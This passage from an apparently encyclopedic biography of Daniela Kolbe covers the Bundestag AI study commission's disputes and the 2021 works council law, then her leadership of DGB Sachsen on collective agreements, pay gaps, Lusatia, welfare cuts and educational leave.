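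A third dispute was about what AI was for. According to the Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz's *Projektgruppe „KI und Wirtschaft“ Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2019), a minority in the economy group held that the state should fund only AI that serves the common good. The Left's Petra Sitte made a similar objection to the whole report, saying that it defined Germany's development only by competition with the United States and China and lacked proposals for building AI on different European values.

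The other parties would not have accepted that they had forgotten values. In September 2020 the CDU/CSU and SPD called for a path based on European values in their joint Bundestag motion, *Zukunftstechnologie Künstliche Intelligenz als Erfolgsfaktor für ein starkes und innovatives Europa*. The title describes AI as a factor for the success of a strong and innovative Europe, which rather supports Sitte's point about priorities. The Left abstained on the final report, and all the other parties voted for it.

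### Human control and very capable AI

When the members defined their subject, they concentrated on "weak" AI, meaning systems for particular tasks that were already in use or realistic within a few years. They set aside very capable AI, writing that no existing system came anywhere near human abilities, that scientists disagreed about how near one could ever come, and that such a development was "very unlikely" in the short or medium term.

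The report does address human control in a more everyday sense. The members insisted that only a person can bear responsibility, however much machines can do. Schröder gave green ratings to ver.di's demands that autonomous weapons be banned, that machines never give people orders, and that AI be demonstrably controllable at all times. The last demand is hard to reconcile with the members' statement that people often struggle to understand why a learning system behaves as it does. The commission's answer was mostly to keep such systems out of certain decisions. This works as long as people decide where to use a system and can switch it off.

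Kolbe presented the report containing this assessment, but she did not necessarily agree with it. The statement on AI that she signed in May 2021 covered discrimination and employees' rights but not loss of control.

Many researchers shared the commission's forecast in 2020, but it has held up poorly because AI came close to human abilities in many fields within a few years. On 29 October 2026 the Greens called for binding safety requirements for powerful and increasingly autonomous systems, according to the Bundestag's *Grüne fordern strengere Sicherheitsvorgaben für KI* (2026). The commission's focus on weak AI was understandable, since it was supposed to propose laws for the next few years, but its one paragraph of reassurance did little to prepare for the possibility that the forecast was wrong.

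### The works council law of 2021

On 21 May 2021 the Bundestag passed the Works Council Modernisation Act, a bill from the SPD labour minister Hubertus Heil. Kolbe and Röspel welcomed it the same day in a joint press release, the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Betriebsräte* (2021). Kolbe signed as chair of the AI commission, but the release is a party statement. Its only quotation is attributed to both of them, so the wording may be his as much as hers.

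They began with the claim that AI had long been "omnipresent" in many companies, from production to the selection of staff. This is hard to reconcile with the 6 percent in the commission's own findings. They were pleased that the law took up first recommendations of the commission, and listed what works councils would gain:

- They could bring in experts to advise them on AI.
- They would have a say in how the company designs its AI applications.
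- Their right to take part in setting guidelines for hiring, transfers and dismissals would also apply when an AI system makes the selection.
- They would get a new right of initiative on training.

The law is somewhat more modest than the list. Suppose a mail-order company with 800 employees wants to buy software that ranks job applicants and plans warehouse shifts. The company must inform the works council while it is still planning, a requirement that now explicitly mentions AI. It must also consult the council about the plans, but can then go ahead without its agreement.

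The works council will probably not understand the software, so it wants an expert. Before 2021 it had to convince the employer, or a labour court, that it needed one. The new law treats an expert as necessary whenever a works council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. The two sides still have to agree on the person and the fee, but the employer can no longer cause delays by disputing the need. For most works councils this was probably the most useful change.

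A company's criteria for ranking applicants count as selection guidelines and need the council's consent. This was already the rule, and the law made clear that it also applies when AI helps to draw up the guidelines. The council can also veto shift software that can monitor how fast people work, under a right that dates from 1972. If talks with the employer about training fail, the council can call in a conciliation board, which can only mediate. The coalition had already agreed on this kind of mediation in early 2018, before the commission existed.

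A year later, the supplier might retrain the software on the company's own hiring decisions, and it might start to rank older applicants lower. Kolbe and Röspel had this situation in mind when they wrote that the SPD had wanted more. They argued that works councils should be able to stay involved in the use of AI after its introduction and prevent discriminatory results, which would also help employees to trust it. They wrote that the CDU/CSU had "blocked" a right of co-determination covering the whole process. The council in the example still has a general duty to monitor equal treatment and can protest, but the new law gave it no power to make the company correct the software.

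Their argument is good, because consent given at the start is worth less when the system can change afterwards. But they did not say how a works council would detect the discrimination. It would need regular access to the system's results and somebody able to analyse them, perhaps for years, and employers could reasonably worry about the cost.

### What became of the recommendations

The commission's approach to risk resembles the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk uses, including software that selects job applicants or assesses employees. The European Commission had already proposed this approach in a white paper in February 2020, eight months before the German report, so the Bundestag commission should not be credited with it. Its members were asking for the European approach to be developed further. Several other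 German bodies were advising on AI at the same time. In a 2019 discussion printed by FIfF, an association of computer professionals, the speakers listed the government's digital council, its data ethics commission and the national ethics council alongside the Bundestag commission, and wondered why there were so many.

The Act also goes beyond what the majority asked for in 2020. It bans some practices, and it puts duties on the developers of general-purpose models regardless of how those models are later used.

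Germany has been slow to apply the AI Act. The Act's bans took effect in February 2025, and member states had until that August to set up supervisory authorities. The Bundestag did not schedule the vote on the German implementing law until 11 June 2026, according to Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über die Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment. The Left, which considered the Act a step in the right direction but far too weak, warned against the proposed changes in a 2026 Bundestag motion.

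The Act also requires employers to tell affected staff and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. It does not give works councils the continuing say that Kolbe and Röspel had asked for in 2021.

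## Trade union leadership in Saxony after parliament

On 22 January 2022, about three months after Kolbe left the Bundestag, a conference of DGB Sachsen, the confederation's Saxon district, elected her deputy chair. She succeeded Anne Neuendorf, according to DGB Sachsen's *Geschäftsbericht 2021 bis 2025*, an account of the district's work on women and equality. The chair was Markus Schlimbach, who had led the district since 2018.

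### What the chair can decide

The DGB's eight member unions negotiate wages, each for its own industries. Only they, not the DGB, can call a strike or sign a collective agreement, a contract that sets pay and hours for a company or a whole industry. When workers at the pasta maker Riesaer Teigwaren went on strike for seven weeks, the DGB could bring supporters to the factory gate, but its chair had no power to start or end the strike.

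DGB Sachsen represents the shared interests of its eight member unions, mostly to the state government and parliament. It has four regions and 13 local associations. It organises the May Day rallies, which drew more than 23,000 people in Saxony in 2025. It also nominates employees as lay judges in the labour and social courts and sends members to the committees that oversee employment agencies and vocational training.

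The chair and the deputy run the district from day to day. They decide what to say in public and which talks to seek, but the conference, held every four years, sets the programme. The member unions fund the DGB from their members' dues, so a chair who took a position that the largest of them rejected would achieve little. Kolbe had also depended on people she could not instruct when she chaired the study commissions, but a union chair, unlike a commission chair, is free to take sides.

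### The election of January 2026

Schlimbach did not stand again after eight years, and on 24 January 2026 the delegates in Dresden elected Kolbe to succeed him. Ralf Hron, until then head of the DGB's southwest Saxony region, became her deputy. The metalworkers' union newsletter *DGB stellt sich im IG Metall Bezirk BBS neu auf* (IG Metall Berlin-Brandenburg-Sachsen, 2026) reports a "convincing majority" for Kolbe. Neither the newsletter nor the state government's press release gives the number of votes.

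The delegates also passed resolutions on free childcare before school age, degree courses that combine university with work in a company, and industrial policy. IG Metall proposed one of the more contested resolutions, on "local content". Under such rules, public buyers would favour goods made at least partly in Europe, especially when spending money from the federal government's 500 billion euro investment fund. The union argued that this would protect jobs covered by collective agreements and make Germany less dependent on other countries. Critics usually object that such rules make public projects more expensive and that other countries may respond with their own rules.

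Another resolution called for an examination of whether to ban the AfD. A DGB district cannot apply for a ban itself. Only the Bundestag, the federal government or the chamber of the states can do so, and the Constitutional Court decides. DGB Sachsen regards the AfD as hostile to employees and refuses to work with it. According to the Sächsischer Landtag's *Sitzordnung* (2026), the AfD holds 40 of the 120 seats in the state parliament, one fewer than the CDU. This makes the union's position difficult, because many employees must have voted for the party and the unions want to recruit them too.

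### The skilled labour alliance

On 18 March 2026 Kolbe became a deputy chair of the Fachkräfteallianz Sachsen, a body in which the state government, employers, unions and local authorities advise on the shortage of skilled workers. The other deputy, Matthias Matz, is chief executive of the state's employers' association. The chair is Sebastian Scheel, a state secretary in the economics ministry (SMWA). In SMWA's *Fachkräfteallianz Sachsen mit neuer Führung* (2026), Kolbe said Saxony's future depended on well-trained people in every field. She named secure jobs, good training and a high level of social security as her aims.

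The ministry expects the working-age population to shrink by about 15,000 a year over the next ten years. DGB Sachsen says 350,000 workers will retire in about the same period. The union's figure is much higher mainly because it leaves out the people who will replace some of those retiring. Both sides accept that there is a shortage, but they disagree about how to attract workers. The unions want to raise pay through more collective agreements.

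### Collective agreements and the pay gap

In July, after a study had counted 20 regional labour disputes in Saxony in 2025, Kolbe called for better collective agreements and for action on the pay gap between east and west, according to n-tv's *20 regionale Arbeitskämpfe in Sachsen im Jahr 2025* (2026).

Saxony regularly comes third or fourth among the German states for regional disputes, behind states with far more people. DGB Sachsen's *Geschäftsbericht 2022–2025*, which Kolbe and Schlimbach introduced together, attributes this to the unions often having to win agreements company by company, so the twenty disputes are not necessarily a sign of union strength. In an industry with a regional agreement, one round of talks can settle pay for hundreds of firms. Negotiating company by company is slow and can fail, as it did at the recycling firm SRW metalfloat near Leipzig, where the union called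 off its strike without a result.

The size of the pay gap depends on the comparison. Shortly before the anniversary of reunification in October, DGB Berlin-Brandenburg's *72 Tage umsonst arbeiten* put it at 12,415 euros a year for full-time employees, or almost 20 percent. DGB Sachsen had earlier estimated it at about 10,000 euros for Saxony alone. The confederation's national leadership made the strongest claim about a remedy, promising in the title of *klartext Nr. 35/2026* (2026) that the gap closes with a collective agreement.

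The pay statistics support this only in part. The news app behind Particle.news' *Saxony Full-Time Pay Up 4.4% in 2025 as Wage Gaps Persist* summarised figures from the state's statistics office:

| Full-time employees in Saxony, 2025 | Average gross pay per year |
|---|---|
| All | about €53,600 |
| With a collective agreement | €59,927 |
| Without one | €48,208 |
| In companies with up to nine staff | €42,890 |
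| In companies with 1,000 or more staff | €63,693 |

Employees covered by a collective agreement earned 24 percent more than those without one. Some of that difference reflects the size of the employer, because large companies generally pay better and are also more likely to have an agreement. Saxony has few large companies, and more agreements would not change that. They would probably narrow the pay gap between east and west, but are unlikely to close it.

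Only about 42 percent of Saxon employees have a collective agreement, the lowest share of any state. According to Particle.news, Kolbe wanted the state to give public contracts and subsidies only to employers that have one. DGB Sachsen complains that the cheapest bidder still wins public contracts in Saxony, and that the authorities often have to pay extra later to get the work finished. The 2019 coalition promised to reform the procurement law, but the CDU drew out the process until the parliamentary term ended. The CDU and SPD coalition formed in 2024 has promised the reform again.

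Employers argue that agreements are voluntary and that a company should not lose public work for staying out of one. They add that small firms would stop bidding if the paperwork grew. In November Jörg Brückner, the president of Saxony's employers, warned that the economy was losing competitiveness and called for urgent reforms, according to Die Sachsen News' *Jörg Brückner bleibt sächsischer Arbeitgeberpräsident* (2026). The concern about small firms is serious in Saxony. A rule requiring bidders to pay the agreed wage on the public job itself would address much of it, since they would not have to sign an agreement for the whole company. Kolbe's demand seems to go further, especially on subsidies.

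### Jobs in Lusatia

Lusatia is a lignite mining region in eastern Saxony and southern Brandenburg. Germany plans to stop burning coal by 2038 at the latest and has promised its coal regions up to 40 billion euros to adapt. Kolbe visited the region's Boxberg power station in the summer of 2023 as deputy chair. On 31 August 2026 she opened the DGB's annual Lusatia conference in Hoyerswerda, together with Nele Techen from the neighbouring district and Marko Schmidt from a DGB project on the coal regions.

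Kolbe and Techen had written in the invitation, which DGB Sachsen (2026) published, that they expected "concrete answers" from the federal and state governments. They asked what had become of lasting plans for new industries and jobs, and wrote that the change would succeed only if people in the region had a strong voice in it. Die Sachsen News' *DGB fordert Investitionen und sichere Jobs für die Lausitz* (2026) sums up the DGB's message on the day as a call for investment and secure jobs.

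Officials from the federal economics ministry and both state governments were scheduled to reply. In January, the CDU groups in the state parliaments of Saxony-Anhalt and Saxony had described the problem differently in their *Gemeinsames Beschlusspapier Winterklausur Sachsen Anhalt Sachsen* (2026). They thanked the federal government for the coal money and asked for more flexible rules so that none of it would lapse.

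The two complaints are compatible, but flexibility alone would do little for a power station worker. A large part of the money goes to public projects such as railway lines, research institutes and town centres. These can make a region more attractive to employers, but they do not in themselves replace an industrial job with union pay, and new employers may arrive years after the old ones have left. The invitation raised this problem without naming an industry that should come or a number of jobs, though one of the conference's four forums dealt with a plan to attract clean-technology factories.

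### The welfare state and the state budget

In September the DGB called for street protests against cuts to the welfare state. The Saxon rally took place in Leipzig on 26 September under the slogan "hands off our welfare state". The DGB counted about 175,000 people at its events that day, according to Wompel (2026) in *Gewerkschaften, Sozialabbau und Widerstand*, a collection of texts on a left-wing labour website. Because the DGB organised the events, its count is probably somewhat high.

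Two days earlier, n-tv's *Gewerkschaft ruft zu Protest gegen Sozialabbau auf* (2026) reported that the union side wanted clear rules for social justice and an industrial policy that protects employees while their industries change. These are positions of the organisation Kolbe leads, and nothing suggests she disagreed with them. They were also awkward for her, because the SPD had governed with the CDU/CSU in Berlin since 2025. As general secretary in 2018, she had defended such a coalition to her party's members.

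Supporters of cuts argue that an ageing country cannot keep paying for more pensions and care out of wages. Social contributions already take more than 40 percent of gross pay, split between employer and employee, and employers say this makes new jobs too expensive. In a 2025 exchange recorded in the Sächsischer Landtag's magazine, one speaker said that social spending was about 30 percent of economic output, that the welfare state was not bloated, and that a wealth tax should help fund it. Peter Wilhelm Patt of the CDU replied that wealthy people invest and create jobs, and that the state should cut its own bureaucracy first. DGB Sachsen sides with the first speaker and has called for a wealth tax and higher inheritance taxes. Such taxes could relieve wages, but they would not change the ratio of pensioners to workers.

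The district made a similar argument about Saxony's own budget. When the government brought its draft for 2027 and 2028 to parliament on 26 August, the DGB and its allies invited members of what they call the democratic parties to talk at a long table, as DGB Sachsen's *Dialog zum Doppelhaushalt* announced. A 2024 study published by the DGB and the SPD-aligned Friedrich Ebert Foundation found that Saxony needed to invest 44 billion euros over ten years, or 4.4 billion a year. The state spends roughly 25 billion a year. DGB Sachsen blames the strict limit on borrowing in the state's constitution, which only a two-thirds majority can change.

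The state government sees its record more favourably. Michael Kretschmer, the CDU premier, said in November 2025 that Saxony was on a good course and that the current budget was a stable basis for investing in industries with a future (Medienservice Sachsen, 2025).

### Paid educational leave

The campaign for educational leave is the best example of what a DGB district can achieve without the power to strike. Most German states entitle employees to some days of paid leave each year for courses of their choice, but Saxony and Bavaria did not.

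The unions wanted employees in Saxony to have a right to five days a year, on full pay, for training in voluntary work, politics and social questions. Without such a law, a worker who coaches a youth football team, for example, has to use her holiday to take a five-day course for volunteers, or hope that her employer gives her the time off. At the average Saxon full-time wage, five days of leave cost an employer about 1,030 euros per worker, before social contributions, and three days about 620 euros.

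Employers object to paying for courses that may have nothing to do with the job, and small firms find it hard to cover for absent staff. The total cost would probably be low, because only a few percent of employees in states with such laws use them in a given year. But such low use also means the right will not do much for education.

In 2023 more than 70 organisations formed an alliance for the five days, with support from the SPD, the Greens and the Left. The alliance chose a *Volksantrag*, a petition that obliges the state parliament to consider a bill if at least 40,000 voters sign it. From late August 2023 volunteers collected signatures at strikes, at the Leipzig marathon and at the Christmas parties of sports clubs. On 21 August 2024, eleven days before the state election, the alliance submitted more than 55,000 confirmed signatures.

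The timing helped because a new coalition was being negotiated, and trade unionists sat on the SPD's side in five of the seven working groups. The CDU agreed to three days, whereas the previous coalition had promised only to look into the idea. Parliament held its first reading of the petition's bill on 28 March 2025.

Five days of educational leave never had a majority without the CDU or the AfD. The three parties that had backed the petition held 23 of 120 seats, or 38 with the left-populist BSW. The compromise was not certain to pass either, because the CDU and SPD together had 51 seats and needed ten more votes if every member voted. DGB Sachsen was openly unsure whether the CDU would keep its word, and its report went to press before parliament had decided. Educational leave was still a main topic at the conference that elected Kolbe in January 2026. The best-documented gain is therefore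 the coalition's commitment to three days, under which the football coach would still have to use two days of her holiday.

Kolbe was deputy chair throughout the campaign, so she shared responsibility for it, and she co-signed the foreword to the report that presents it as a success. DGB Sachsen gives much of the credit to its regions, above all Leipzig and northern Saxony, which collected 21,000 signatures. It does not say who had the idea or who negotiated the three days, and Kolbe's old contacts in the SPD are not proof that she did either.

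### AI at work

Kolbe has said little about AI in her main published texts as a union leader. In the foreword of late 2025, she and Schlimbach named digitalisation as one of three changes affecting almost every job, alongside the shift to a climate-neutral economy and the ageing of the population. They did not mention AI, and Kolbe did not mention it in her March 2026 statement on skilled workers or in the invitation to the Lusatia conference that August.

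These are short texts on other subjects, and she may well have talked about AI at union meetings or in interviews. Still, it is a little surprising that she didn't mention AI in a foreword about changes at work, after chairing a commission on it for two years.

The foreword repeats the main idea of her 2021 press release on works councils. She and Schlimbach complained that employees feel the effects of these changes but "far too rarely" have a say in how they happen. In the press release Kolbe had called for a specific right, but the foreword applies the complaint to all kinds of change and doesn't propose any specific right.
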